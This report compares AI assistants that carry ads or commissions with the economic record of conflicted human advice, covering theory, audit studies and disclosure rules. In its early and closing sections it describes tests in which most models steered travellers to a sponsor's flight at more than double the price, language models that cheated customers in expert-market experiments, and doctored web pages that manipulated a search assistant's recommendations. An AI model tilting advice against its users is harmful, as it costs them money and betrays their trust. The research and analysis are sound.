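# Commercial incentives in AI assistant recommendations, judged against the record of conflicted advice

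## Conflicted advice and the question it raises about AI assistants

Conflicted advice is advice from someone who earns more if the client chooses one option than another. Economists have studied it for decades among stockbrokers, insurance agents, doctors and mechanics. It now also concerns AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which people ask what to buy, borrow and book. Some of the companies behind these assistants have begun to sell advertising. Google put ads into its AI-written search summaries on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026, as *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) records.

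Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 AI models as the assistant on a flight booking website. A traveller has to get from New York to Mumbai today and asks for a flight. The two available economy flights leave at most an hour and a half apart. One costs about $600 and the other about $1,350, and only the airline with the more expensive flight pays the website a share of the fare. Most of the models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time.

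The airline pays the website a commission, which is a payment to an adviser that depends on what the client buys. In one version of the test the commission was 10% of the fare, so the website would earn $135 on a $1,350 ticket, while the traveller would pay $750 more than necessary.

If the two flights differ only in price, the more expensive one is a dominated product, which means it is worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. Such products are useful to researchers because it is hard to think of a good reason to pay double for the same seat. A client may have good reasons for wanting a riskier fund or a longer stopover, and someone who sees only the sale cannot rule those reasons out. The Mumbai flights were nearly equal apart from price, but arrival times differed by up to two and a quarter hours, and one airline made two stops where the others made one.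 Wu and colleagues picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so these differences could not consistently favour the sponsors.

The website could also disclose the arrangement to the traveller. Disclosure means telling the client that the adviser or assistant has a financial interest. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes holding conversational assistants to a legal duty of loyalty. It gives the example of a user who asks about small-business loans on a platform that payday lenders have funded. The duty would require the platform to reveal the funding. No such duty covers assistants today, according to the proposal, and an assistant could favour an advertiser without the user's knowledge.

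### Why clients struggle to judge advice

A suspicious traveller can compare fares on a second website, but much advice can't be checked this way. Economists use the term "credence good", introduced by Michael Darby and Edi Karni in 1973, for a good whose quality the buyer often cannot judge even after using it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a car repair. If the car runs again after the mechanic has replaced the engine, the owner knows that the problem is gone but not whether a small adjustment would have done as well.

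How a dishonest expert cheats depends on what the customer can verify, so a safeguard against one kind of fraud can encourage another. Suppose a customer pays only if the car works but cannot see what the mechanic did. A dishonest mechanic can then profit by making a minor repair and billing for a major one. Asking to see the replaced part prevents that fraud, but it gives a mechanic who still wants to cheat a reason to carry out the major repair unnecessarily.

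Dulleck and Kerschbamer also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. This is consistent with doctors selling more surgery to people who cannot judge whether they need it, although medical families may also differ in their health or their willingness to have surgery.

Financial advice is harder still to judge because most of it concerns distant goals such as retirement. Reuter and Schoar (2024), in *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice*, point out that both households and researchers learn only slowly whether such advice was good. The clients who know least about finance have the most to gain from advice but are the least likely to notice when it is bad. Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Financial Advice*, conclude that conflicts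 of interest can make advice harmful, especially for consumers who are not wary enough.

Erlei (2025) observes in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* that a person who relies on an AI assistant for expert knowledge is in much the same position, because the consumer cannot adequately evaluate the assistant's expertise. Even the flight is partly a credence good, because people use an assistant partly to avoid searching, and a traveller who does not search never sees the fare that the assistant left out.

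### Who runs the assistant, and who pays

An assistant's answers are written by a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text. The company that trains the model is the developer, and the company that deploys it in a product is the operator. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a booking website may use another firm's model. The operator steers the model with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally does not see. In the Mumbai test, Wu and colleagues used the system prompt to tell the model that it was working for a flight booking website and to ask it to favour three named airlines. One version read, "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners." The researchers kept the request mild to leave the model room to put the traveller first.

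Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, describes the arrangement as a triad of user, assistant and developer. A company controls how the assistant behaves and what it remembers, and can revise it at any time, even though the user seems to be dealing with the assistant alone. When one company trains the model and another deploys it, Lange holds each responsible for the features it controls. On that view, the booking website is responsible for its system prompt, and the developer for whatever its training has made the model ready to do.

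These companies can make money in several ways. The user may pay for a subscription. An advertiser may pay the operator each time an ad appears or someone clicks on it, and a seller may pay a commission on each sale. The operator may in turn pay the developer to use the model. An operator can also profit by steering users towards its own products, without any payment from an outside company. A subscription alone gives the operator no reason to prefer one airline to another, though it does give the operator a reason to keep the user subscribed.

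Human advisers' incentives vary in the same way. Reuter and Schoar contrast US brokers, who earn commissions only when clients buy or sell, with registered investment advisers, who take a percentage of the client's assets and so have an incentive to bring in more assets. The conflict also depends on the task. Helping a client pay less tax usually suits both sides, but a broker loses money when the client pays less commission.

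### Ads, paid answers and wrong answers

When OpenAI announced its test of ads in January 2026, it promised to label them and keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers. It also promised that advertising would not change what the assistant says in those answers, which this report calls answer independence. These ads are sponsored placements, meaning positions or mentions that a seller has paid for. A sponsored placement may influence the user, as an advertisement printed next to a product review may influence a reader, but it does not change the advice as long as OpenAI maintains answer independence.

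Payment can distort an assistant's recommendations in more ways than replacing one product with another. Wu and colleagues list seven situations in which the interests of the user and the company diverge. The assistant can interrupt a purchase to suggest a sponsor's product, describe that product in glowing terms, or conceal its flaws or the sponsorship itself. It can also send the user to a paid service for a task it could have done itself, or recommend something harmful, such as a predatory loan.

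Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, give a definition that covers all such cases. They measure commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

In this expression, x is the promoted product, u is the user's preferences, and c is the context, such as the conversation so far. The first term is the probability that the assistant recommends x, or that the user selects it, when a company makes a commercial intervention π, such as adding a line to the system prompt. The second term is the same probability for the same user and context without any intervention. If an assistant would recommend the more expensive flight in 5 of 100 conversations without the sponsor's instruction and in 60 with it, the influence is 55 percentage points. The second term is easy to guess for dominated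 products, because an assistant with no sponsor has little reason to recommend them.

Outside such clean cases the baseline is hard to establish, since assistants also give bad advice that nobody has paid for. A model may have outdated prices or an unexplained leaning towards certain brands. A seller may also manipulate the assistant from outside. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which doctored web pages made Microsoft's Bing two and a half times as likely to recommend a camera. They count this as commercial influence, alongside paid advertising and a platform's favouring of its own products, but propose a different remedy for it, better security. This report does not count it as conflicted advice, because the company behind the assistant earns nothing from it.

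Human advisers can be sincerely wrong as well. Reuter and Schoar describe a study of Canadian advisers who bought the same expensive, actively managed funds for themselves as for their clients, and whose own portfolios continued to do badly after they left the industry. Taking away their commissions would not have corrected their belief in those funds.

Qiu and Mei concede that a commercial slant is inherently hard to tell apart from an ordinary bias of the model, since both work through what an answer emphasises and omits. Users are in a worse position than researchers to tell the difference. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2026), in *OpenAI's New Business Model*, objects that labelling ads does little to settle the matter, because users without access to the training process cannot audit whether a company has subtly tilted the answers themselves. This is not evidence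 that any company has done so, but it means ordinary users have to take a promise of independent answers on trust.

### Human advisers as a yardstick

The argument for judging AI assistants by the record of human advisers is that both can have the same conflict of interest. A client depends on an adviser who knows more, a third party pays that adviser when the client buys, and the client has trouble telling whether the payment affected the advice.

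The record of conflicted human advice is also long and comes from real markets. Reuter and Schoar review evidence from bank account records, misconduct registers, comparisons of funds sold by brokers with funds investors buy directly, and audit studies, in which trained people pose as customers and record the advice they get. Governments have tried disclosure rules, stricter legal duties and bans on commissions, and researchers have measured some of the results. The assistants that carry ads began doing so only in 2025 and 2026, so they cannot yet have a record this long.

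Reuter and Schoar argue that conflicted advice should be judged against what the client would have done without it. A nervous saver who would otherwise have left a pension in cash may gain from a broker who recommends an overpriced share fund. By the same reasoning, a free assistant funded by advertising could leave its users better off than having no assistant at all. Other things equal, they would still do better with unbiased advice.

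The comparison with human advisers weakens in several places, including scale. Human advice varies greatly from one adviser to the next. In Canadian data on more than 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients, which Reuter and Schoar summarise, the adviser's identity explained far more of the variation in clients' portfolios than the clients' own circumstances did. A single language model may serve millions of people, so one sentence in a system prompt can bias the advice to all of them at once, and one correction can reach them just as quickly.

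A model also has no income of its own. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025), a paper on AI in financial planning, suggests hopefully that automated advisers need not share the self-interest of human ones, but adds that revenue models and engagement targets can bring the conflict back. Lange sees a deeper difference, which is that a human adviser's commission is separate from her advice, whereas a commercial measure such as user retention can be part of what the developer trains the assistant to maximise. How much this matters depends on whether the payment influences the assistant through its system prompt or its training. The booking website can delete a sentence from its system prompt, which is arguably a cleaner remedy than any available for a broker with twenty years of sales habits. A company that had trained a model to generate sales could not fix the problem that way. Lange's argument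 is mainly about engagement, though, so applying it to product commissions is an inference.

Human advisers also have scruples, while a model has only those that its training and instructions give it. In Erlei's experimental markets, where experts could cheat their customers, human experts were often more honest than pure self-interest would predict. When language models played the experts, traded with other models and faced no liability for bad outcomes, they consistently tried to cheat, though less so when instructed to care about others. But a model's instructions, unlike a person's motives, can be published. When human experts handed their decisions to a model and customers could see which objective they had given it, customers favoured experts who had chosen one that considered others' interests, and the market worked much better. These gains disappeared when the objectives were hidden.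 Outside the laboratory, a company's account of its own objectives may not be credible, and Erlei suggests that regulation may be necessary to make it so.

Conflicted advice is far easier to test in a model than in a human adviser. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of traveller. No researcher can send the same client to the same broker a hundred times and have the broker forget every visit. This repetition makes the results more precise, but Wu and colleagues wrote the system prompts themselves and used fares as the main source of conflict, whereas an audit study records what happens in an actual adviser's office.

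Finally, a company can alter an assistant overnight, or between two bookings by the same traveller, so a test result applies only to one version of one model under one set of instructions. Evidence on human advisers also goes out of date, though more slowly, because brokers change their habits over years. Most of the European bank data that Reuter and Schoar review predate the EU investor-protection rules of November 2007.

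With those limits in mind, the same two questions apply to human advisers and AI assistants. How much does payment change the advice they give? And which safeguards reduce that effect without depriving people of advice that leaves them better off?

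## Why a paid adviser may recommend the worse product

Economists usually explain conflicted advice as a trade-off between what a sale pays the adviser and what the adviser may lose from a bad one. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) describes a client who must choose between two products, A and B, and cannot tell which is more suitable. The adviser can judge this better than the client, but not with certainty. After hearing about the client's income, taxes and plans, the adviser forms a belief q, the probability that A is the better match.

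The sellers pay the adviser commissions, f_A for a sale of A and f_B for a sale of B. The adviser also bears a cost, w, if the client buys the wrong product. This cost can be a fine, the loss of a licence or reputation, or simply distress at having harmed the client. The adviser recommends A whenever q is at least

q* = 1/2 − (f_A − f_B) / 2w

With equal commissions, q* is one half, so the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit the client. If A pays $1,000 more than B and w is $2,500, q* falls to 0.3, and the adviser recommends A even to clients for whom it has only a 30% chance of being the better match. The adviser still recommends B to clients for whom it is clearly right. A modest difference in commission changes the advice only in fairly close cases, which are also the hardest for an outsider to criticise.

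### An example with a plainly worse product

If the extra commission is as large as w, q* drops to zero and the adviser recommends A to everyone, even when certain that B is better. Inderst and Ottaviani set this case aside because it does not arise when their two sellers compete. It is still the relevant case for dominated products, where the adviser has no doubt about which is better. The products in their model differ in how well they fit a client, not in quality, so the example below adapts the model.

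Suppose the worse product pays the adviser $2,000 more and leaves the client $3,000 worse off. There is a 2% chance that a regulator will discover the sale and impose a $40,000 fine, which makes the expected penalty $800. The adviser also cares about the client to some degree, and counts each dollar the client loses as a fraction α of a dollar lost personally. The adviser recommends the worse product if

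2,000 > 800 + 3,000α

or in other words if α is below 0.4. Someone who values a client's dollar at 30 cents makes the sale, and someone who values it at 50 cents does not.

Doubling either the fine, to $80,000, or the chance of discovery lowers the threshold to about 0.13. With a $100,000 fine, the expected penalty equals the extra commission, so even an adviser who doesn't care about clients gains nothing from the sale. Cutting the extra commission also lowers the threshold, to 0.2 at $1,400 and to zero at $800.

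A more caring adviser does not change the threshold of 0.4 but is more likely to be above it. The seller must also offer more to sway such an adviser, with the extra payment rising from more than $1,100 when α is 0.1 to more than $2,300 when α is 0.5. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, sellers respond by lowering their commissions, because each dollar of commission shifts fewer recommendations when advisers care more.

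A Dutch experiment suggests that advisers' concern for the client can change from one conversation to the next. Weitzel and Kirchler (2021), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, sent trained customers to 201 bank branches to ask about an €8,000 car loan. The customers mentioned that they had €12,000 in savings, so they had little need to borrow. About 46% of advisers favoured the loan, but 30% did when the customer began by asking about the purpose of the ethical oath that all Dutch bank employees take.

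Fear of punishment is an unlikely explanation, since the body that enforces the oath covers some 87,000 employees and ruled on at most 24 cases a year between 2016 and 2019. These advisers also earned no commissions, which Dutch law had forbidden since 2013, although their banks still profited from loans. Weitzel and Kirchler cannot say whether the question appealed to the advisers' conscience or only served as a reminder.

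### When a firm pays the salesperson

An independent adviser bears the penalty for an unsuitable sale. In *Misselling through Agents* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009), a firm bears it instead and decides how to pay a salesperson who must both find customers and advise them. When the salesperson reports no sale, the firm cannot tell whether he didn't look for customers or found one and honestly advised against buying. The firm has to reward sales to make him look, but he then has a reason to sell to everyone he finds, whether or not the product suits them.

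The firm can reduce poor advice by paying advisers a higher salary and withholding pay when a customer complains. Because this is expensive, the firm tolerates some sales on which it expects to lose money after penalties. An owner who did the selling would turn those customers away. In this model, larger penalties and better monitoring both raise the standard of advice. Financial institutions reportedly paid £12 billion in compensation for poor advice after a 1994 review of private pension sales in the United Kingdom.

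### Wary clients, naive clients and competition

A wary client, unlike one who simply follows the advice, knows that sellers pay commissions and guesses the amounts correctly on average without seeing them. Such a client will pay less for a product that the adviser has reason to push. If the two sellers have equal costs, they pay equal commissions, so the advice is unbiased, though clients may pay for the commissions through higher prices. If one seller has lower costs, it pays the higher commission and gets more recommendations, which can be efficient because its product takes fewer resources to supply.

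This reassuring result holds only if both sellers pay commissions. Inderst and Ottaviani point out that when the customer's alternative is to buy nothing, no rival commission offsets the seller's, so any commission biases the advice. The same reasoning applies when the alternative is a cheap index fund that pays advisers nothing.

A naive client believes that the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit the client, regardless of commissions. Such clients seem to be common. Inderst and Ottaviani cite a survey of about 6,000 recent buyers of investment products in Europe. More than half thought that advisers, or the staff of a firm selling its own products, gave completely independent advice.

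Competition from honest advisers who charge a fee and refuse commissions fails to protect these clients. Inderst and Ottaviani explain why, and some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose an honest adviser charges $100 for a consultation, and a naive client expects half of all consultations to end in advice to buy. A rival charges no fee but adds $180 to the price of the product. The client expects to pay the $180 half the time, or $90 on average, and chooses the rival. But the rival earns a commission and advises 70 clients in 100 to buy, so it and the seller together collect an average of $126 per client. That is more than the honest adviser's $100, although the client expected to pay less.

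Even if competition forced firms to return all their profits to clients, some clients would still own the wrong product. Competition can also make the advice worse. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model of the sales force, more rivals make customers harder to find, so firms offer stronger sales incentives and salespeople become less selective about whom they sell to.

Commissions reward an adviser for effort, and some clients prefer them to a fee they must pay even if they buy nothing. An adviser who takes commissions is therefore not necessarily exploiting clients.

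### Advisers who believe in what they sell

All of this assumes that the adviser knows which product is better. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018), the Canadian study mentioned earlier, tested that assumption with the records of two firms from 1999 to 2013. The data covered almost 500,000 clients and 3,276 advisers who kept their own investments at their own firm. The advisers earned commissions, often around 5% of a purchase followed by a smaller payment each year, and had no fiduciary duty, the legal duty of loyalty to a client's interest. If they were knowingly selling poor funds for the commission, we would expect them to have bought something better for themselves.

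| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly fund charges | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Share of investments in index funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Average past-year performance rank of funds bought (100 = best) | 60 | 63 |
| Yearly turnover in ordinary, non-retirement accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Yearly return against a risk-adjusted benchmark, after fees and rebates | −3.2% | −3.0% |

The advisers made the same mistakes as their clients, often to a greater degree. They paid high fees, bought the previous year's best performers and traded frequently. Their returns were slightly better only because they received commissions on their own purchases.

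Linnainmaa and colleagues found little sign that advisers buy bad funds so they can truthfully tell clients, "I own it myself." More than 400 advisers left the business during the study period, and most kept their portfolios at the firm. They continued to buy funds that were about as expensive, relative to similar funds, as the ones they had bought before. Active advisers would also have earned about 0.75 percentage points a year more by copying their clients' portfolios exactly. An adviser buying bad funds for show would have no reason to buy even worse ones that the clients did not own.

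The advisers' beliefs also affected their clients. When an adviser died, retired or left, the clients usually moved together to another adviser at the same firm. Before the move, about 1% of a client's purchases matched something the future adviser bought within a month, and that share more than quadrupled afterwards. Clients of the worst-performing tenth of advisers earned 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients of the best-performing tenth.

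This is strong evidence that many advisers were sincere, but it does not show that commissions are harmless. In an earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), the same economists reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves, although differences in belief explained most of the variation in what advisers earned. They also caution that other firms may hire people because they sincerely favour expensive products. The two Canadian firms did not select advisers in this way, but market pressures may have had a similar effect, because someone who sincerely believes in funds that pay commissions can make a living as an adviser more easily than someone who believes in index funds.

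### Agreeing with the client's mistakes

Some advisers recognize a client's mistake but endorse it anyway to win trust or keep the business, a practice called catering. Weitzel and Kirchler cite audit evidence suggesting that this happens, since advisers often reinforced clients' errors when it served their own interests.

An adviser can have a reason to cater to a client even when every product pays the same. Suppose a client wants to buy last year's best-performing fund, and the adviser would earn $1,000 from either that fund or a more sensible one. If there is a 30% chance that the client will leave when the adviser disagrees, honest advice costs the adviser $300 on average. An adviser who charges a percentage of the client's assets faces the same temptation.

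In the Canadian data, clients' tastes persisted when they changed advisers. Among clients who had to switch, differences between clients alone explained 31% of the variation in how expensive their funds were, and adding differences between advisers raised this to 48%. Advisers could produce this pattern by catering to clients or by simply respecting their preferences.

These causes call for different remedies. Lower commissions and larger fines give an adviser who knows that a product is bad less reason to recommend it, but they have much less effect on one who thinks it is good. In the earlier example, an adviser who mistakenly believed that the worse product would save the client $3,000 would recommend it more eagerly the more he cared about the client. Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest better education or screening for such advisers, but warn that regulators would then have to define good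 advice, and that barriers to entering the profession could make advice more expensive. An adviser who caters to clients may need no education, and the remedy would be pay that depends less on pleasing them.

### The same forces in a language model

A language model earns nothing, so a commission can influence it only through something the company operating it does, such as the system-prompt request in the flight-booking test by Wu and colleagues. This arrangement is more like a firm and its salesperson than an independent adviser, because the company collects the money, answers for bad sales and directs the model.

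Unlike a human adviser, an AI model needs no bonus to work, so its operator does not have to accept bad sales as a side effect of motivating staff. If Inderst and Ottaviani's reasoning carries over, an operator facing the same penalties as a brokerage should want a higher standard of advice than the brokerage would. That holds only if the penalties are real and the model follows its instructions reliably.

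A fine cannot deter the model, so it works only if it leads the company to change the model's instructions or training. It could still be a powerful deterrent to the company, because a regulator who found one bad instruction would have evidence about every conversation where the model was given it.

Wu and colleagues use the term "moral override" for a model's tendency to put the traveller first despite the operator's request, which is comparable to an adviser's concern for the client. They fitted a formula to the models' choices to estimate how much weight the models gave to the traveller's interests and to the operator's. The weight on the traveller corresponds to α, although it describes a pattern in the model's answers and need not involve any feeling for the traveller.

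An adviser's mistaken belief corresponds to the brand leanings that a model may pick up from its training text. Linnainmaa and colleagues could observe what advisers did without clients to persuade only after those advisers left the industry. A researcher can test a model by deleting the sponsor's instruction and asking again. If the model still recommends the expensive fund, the instruction was not the only cause. The training text, or a payment that influenced the training, may also be responsible.

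## What undercover visits and sales records show about financial advisers

Theory doesn't establish how often a commission leads an adviser to recommend the worse product. Researchers have looked for evidence in audit studies, which record what advisers tell people posing as customers, and in sales records, which show what clients bought and how it performed.

### Four portfolios in Boston

For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent people trained to pose as customers to financial advisers in the Boston area. They made 284 visits between April and August 2008, according to *Redefining “Suitable” Financial Advice* (2018) by ideas42, a behavioural research organisation that worked on the study. Ordinary savers could reach advisers of this kind through a bank, brokerage or investment advisory firm. The advisers' pay normally depended on the fees their sales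 generated, not on how well their clients' investments performed.

The researchers hired professional mystery shoppers, half in their thirties and half in their early fifties, and briefly trained them in finance. Each shopper asked an adviser how to invest retirement savings held outside an employer's plan. The researchers randomly assigned each shopper one of four portfolios to present. After the meeting, the shopper had 24 hours to fill out an online survey about what the adviser had asked and recommended.

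Real clients who own index funds probably know more about investing than those who chase last year's winners, and an adviser might treat them differently for that reason alone. Randomly assigning the portfolios averages out such differences, so any remaining gap in the advice is a response to the portfolio and the beliefs that go with it.

The four portfolios set the adviser's interest against the client's in some visits but not in others:

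| What the customer presents | What helps the client | What pays the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the money in a sector that did well last year, and a wish to find more like it | Dropping the idea | Going along with it, because each switch earns fees |
| 30% of the money in the employer's own shares | Selling shares to spread the risk | Selling shares, because the switch earns fees |
| A diversified portfolio with low-fee index funds | Keeping it | Moving the money elsewhere |
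| Cash, and a wish for higher returns | Investing the cash | Investing the cash |

Advisers suggested actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments and charge more for it, in nearly half of the visits. They encouraged index funds in only 21 visits (7.5%). Schoar (2015) told a forum in the US Congress that advisers usually played down fees if they mentioned them at all. Advisers also encouraged customers who wanted to chase past returns.

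Mullainathan and colleagues found that advisers pushed for more expensive, actively managed funds even when the visitor presented the low-fee portfolio. An adviser who only wanted to please the client would have praised that portfolio and left it alone, so catering to the client cannot fully explain the advice. A sincere belief in active management still could, since the Canadian advisers in the previous section bought such funds for themselves.

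ideas42 concludes that self-interest plays a key role in the advice. The pattern fits that conclusion, but the study did not vary how advisers were paid, so it lacks the no-payment baseline in Qiu and Mei's formula. Schoar reports that advisers with a fiduciary duty gave less biased advice than brokers, which points towards incentives, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

The sample is also small and local. The finding that 7.5% of visits ended in a recommendation of index funds is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 5% to 11%. Comparisons between portfolios are less precise. If the researchers divided the visits equally, each portfolio had about 71, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 15 percentage points between two of them. All the visits took place in one metropolitan area over five months, and the customers did not go on to invest. An adviser who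 saw the same client for years might correct mistakes he had let pass at first, or might find more opportunities to sell.

### Life insurance in India

Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, sent undercover customers to life insurance agents in two large Indian cities. The policies recommended there are much harder to defend than actively managed funds, which an adviser in Boston could at least argue might beat the market. About 90% of insurance buyers in India go through an agent, and about a fifth of household savings goes into these policies.

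A term policy pays out only if the customer dies within a fixed period. A whole-life or endowment policy also pays a sum to a customer who survives, so it combines insurance with saving. The same customer could instead buy a cheap term policy and put the rest of the money into government savings certificates, which paid 8% a year and had similar tax advantages. Anagol and colleagues worked out both options for a 35-year-old man, using policies from the private insurer ICICI Prudential:

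| | Ten-year endowment policy | Term policy plus savings |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment | 15,140 rupees | 3,409 for insurance and 11,731 saved |
| Insurance payment if he dies | 200,000 rupees, plus up to 16,000 in bonuses | 2,050,000 rupees, and his family keeps the savings |
| Money if he survives ten years | 137,782 rupees | 169,942 rupees |

For the same yearly payment, the second option gives him about ten times as much insurance and 23% more money at the end. The endowment policy returns less than the 151,400 rupees he would have paid in. Agents still often argued against term insurance, saying that a customer who outlived the policy would have wasted the premiums.

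Part of the difference is hard for customers to see because many of these policies add a bonus each year without compounding it. A policy that adds 6% of the original cover every year for 40 years ends up worth about a third as much as an investment that grows by 6% a year, even though the percentages are the same.

The agent, however, has an incentive to sell the endowment policy. One bank that sold policies for the insurer MetLife could receive up to 35% of the first year's premium on a whole-life policy and 25% on a term policy. At those rates, the agent in the example above would earn about 5,300 rupees for the endowment policy and 850 for the term policy, mostly because the endowment policy has a higher premium rather than a higher commission rate.

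A whole-life policy may still suit someone who struggles to save, because it penalises missed payments. A customer who stops paying within three years can lose everything. Anagol and colleagues doubt that this explains the policies' popularity, since other Indian savings products also restrict withdrawals and pay much better. To rule out this reason for recommending whole-life insurance, they still had customers who needed term insurance say they wanted cheap protection against risk. In the pilot visits, these customers also said they would rather save in a bank.

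In the pilot, only 9% of agents recommended term insurance. In the main experiment, 5% recommended term insurance alone to customers who needed it, and 74% recommended whole-life insurance alone. One agent asked, "You want term: Are you planning on killing yourself?" Another described a whole-life policy as term insurance.

Several precautions make these results more credible. The customers memorised scripts that matched their own family circumstances, and they did not know what the researchers hoped to find. They had to bring back each agent's business card, which made it hard to invent a visit. The researchers also paid an insurance agent to receive some of the customers, without the customers' knowledge, and report whether they kept to the script. At the end, the researchers offered the three remaining customers in the later experiments a bonus towards a life insurance policy of their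 own, and all three chose term insurance.

### How agents treated different customers

Anagol and colleagues also varied what the customers needed and what they believed. Some asked for affordable protection, while others said they lacked the discipline to save. Separately, some said they had heard that term insurance might be good for them, and others said the same about whole-life insurance. An agent who only wanted to match customers with products would have based the recommendation on what the customer needed, regardless of what the customer had heard.

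Customers' needs and beliefs had nearly equal effects on what agents recommended. Agents were 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in the recommendation when the customer needed cheap protection, and 10 points more likely when the customer had heard good things about it. Agents did not correct customers even when the correction would have earned the agent a larger commission, which is consistent with catering to customers' beliefs.

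Agents mostly responded by adding a term policy to a whole-life policy, which makes little sense for a customer who wants only protection. They also seemed to start from what the customer could pay. When customers both needed and favoured term insurance, agents who recommended it told them to buy about 2.3 million rupees of cover for 31,000 rupees a year, while agents who recommended whole-life insurance told them to buy only 522,000 rupees of cover for 28,000 rupees a year. The customers' incomes and families were the same in both cases, so their circumstances didn't justify the difference in cover.

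In another experiment, some customers said they had shopped for policies before and were familiar with the main types, while others said they did not understand life insurance very well. Both groups described the same needs. Agents were 10 percentage points more likely to recommend at least some term insurance to the customers who seemed better informed, but no more likely to recommend it alone. The evidence for this modest effect is weak, since a gap this large would arise by chance nearly one time in ten if knowledge made no difference.

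Competition helped about as little. Some customers said that their information came from another agent from whom they might buy, and others that it came from a friend. Across all visits, mentioning a rival had no clear effect. But when customers needed term insurance and leaned towards whole-life insurance, mentioning a rival made agents about 10 percentage points more likely to include a term policy. With these customers, an agent could win the sale by pointing out something the rival had missed. Anagol and colleagues caution that this tests only one customer's threat to go elsewhere. A more competitive industry might also offer different products and commissions.

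State ownership did not protect customers either. Agents selling for state-owned insurers, mainly the Life Insurance Corporation of India, were 12 percentage points less likely than other agents to include term insurance in their recommendations. They may have exploited customers' greater trust in a public company, or known less about term insurance.

Any of the agents could plausibly have given poor advice out of ignorance. The official study guide for new agents said that nothing else could replicate whole-life insurance, which is wrong if a term policy and a savings account together do the same job better. In the published version of the study, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) added a survey of agents and attributed the poor advice to both commissions and limited knowledge of the products.

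### When one commission became visible

On 1 July 2010, halfway through the research, India's insurance regulator began requiring agents to disclose their commissions on one type of policy, the unit-linked policy, which resembles whole-life insurance but invests the customer's savings in shares. Agents already had to state the total charges on these policies. Now they also had to state how much of those charges they received, which informed customers about the conflict of interest without changing what they knew about the cost.

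Anagol and colleagues sent customers to ask about unit-linked policies before and after the rule took effect. Before the rule, agents recommended these policies in 80% to 90% of visits each week. Afterwards the share dropped immediately to between 40% and 65%. Adjusted for the type of insurer, the meeting place and the individual customer, the fall was 19 percentage points.

The customers got no better advice as a result. Agents recommended ordinary whole-life policies instead of unit-linked ones. The whole-life policies also paid high commissions, but the regulator did not require agents to disclose them. Agents recommended term insurance no more often than before.

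Half of the customers asked directly about commissions, but this made no clear difference. Agents moved away from the policy with both groups, apparently because they preferred to avoid the disclosure altogether.

This part of the study is less secure than the rest because the rule changed for everyone on the same day, so the researchers could not assign only some agents to disclose. More of the later visits also happened to be with agents for the state-owned insurer. But the drop was sudden, and it also appeared among that insurer's agents alone. Because the rule covered only one product among close substitutes, we cannot infer from this result what would have happened if agents had been required to disclose every commission.

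Halan and Sane (2017) cite an estimate that customers in India lost about $28 billion between 2004 and 2011 through the mis-selling of policies that combine insurance with saving.

### What regulators find when they go shopping

Regulators also send out mystery shoppers, mainly to check whether firms follow the rules. One of the most recent exercises comes from France's financial markets regulator, the Autorité des Marchés Financiers (AMF). Its *Mystery shopping visits to bank branches* describes 145 visits to 11 large banks between September 2025 and February 2026. Some shoppers posed as cautious savers and others as savers willing to take risks.

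Advisers explained the fees on investment accounts in 29% of visits by cautious savers and 36% of visits by the others. They explained the fees on the investments they recommended in less than a third of visits, and asked about risk tolerance in only about half. Only 9% of cautious savers reported receiving the official documents that describe a product and its costs, compared with 23% in the AMF's previous campaign, in 2022. The Boston advisers were similarly reluctant to discuss fees, although those visits took place in another country almost two decades earlier.

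The French exercise also addresses a weakness of the Boston audit, which stopped before any purchase. In most of the French visits the shopper left without opening an account, but in some the shopper opened one and invested money. Advisers in those visits asked more thorough questions, explained costs more often and handed over documents more consistently, though still not as often as the rules require. An audit without purchases may therefore make advisers look more careless than they are with actual buyers. But by the time an adviser explains the costs, the client may already have decided what to buy.

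Regulators find it much harder to judge whether the recommended product was right. A 2011 study for the European Commission sent shoppers on 1,200 visits in 27 countries and rated the advice unsuitable almost 60% of the time. Anagol and colleagues object that it counted recommendations of shares or mutual funds as too risky, although under standard economic theory most people should own some shares. The French results can be disputed on the same grounds. Banks offered funds invested in shares to 53% of cautious savers, up from 18% in 2022. They may have begun to sell unsuitable risks, or they may have stopped steering cautious people away from useful investments.

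In a review published in 2013, Britain's Financial Services Authority, the predecessor of the Financial Conduct Authority, sent mystery shoppers on 231 visits to six banks and building societies. It judged the advice unsuitable in 11% of cases. In another 15%, the adviser had not collected enough information to tell whether the advice was suitable. The gap between 11% and 60% doesn't show that British advisers are more honest than other European advisers, because the two studies defined bad advice differently.

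Studies that rely on customers' impressions of financial advice call for caution. In 2012 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission published a study of 64 people who had sought advice about retirement. Experts graded 39% of the advice poor, 3% good and the rest adequate, yet 86% of the clients believed they had received good advice. We would expect this of a credence good, whose quality is hard for buyers to judge even after they have bought it.

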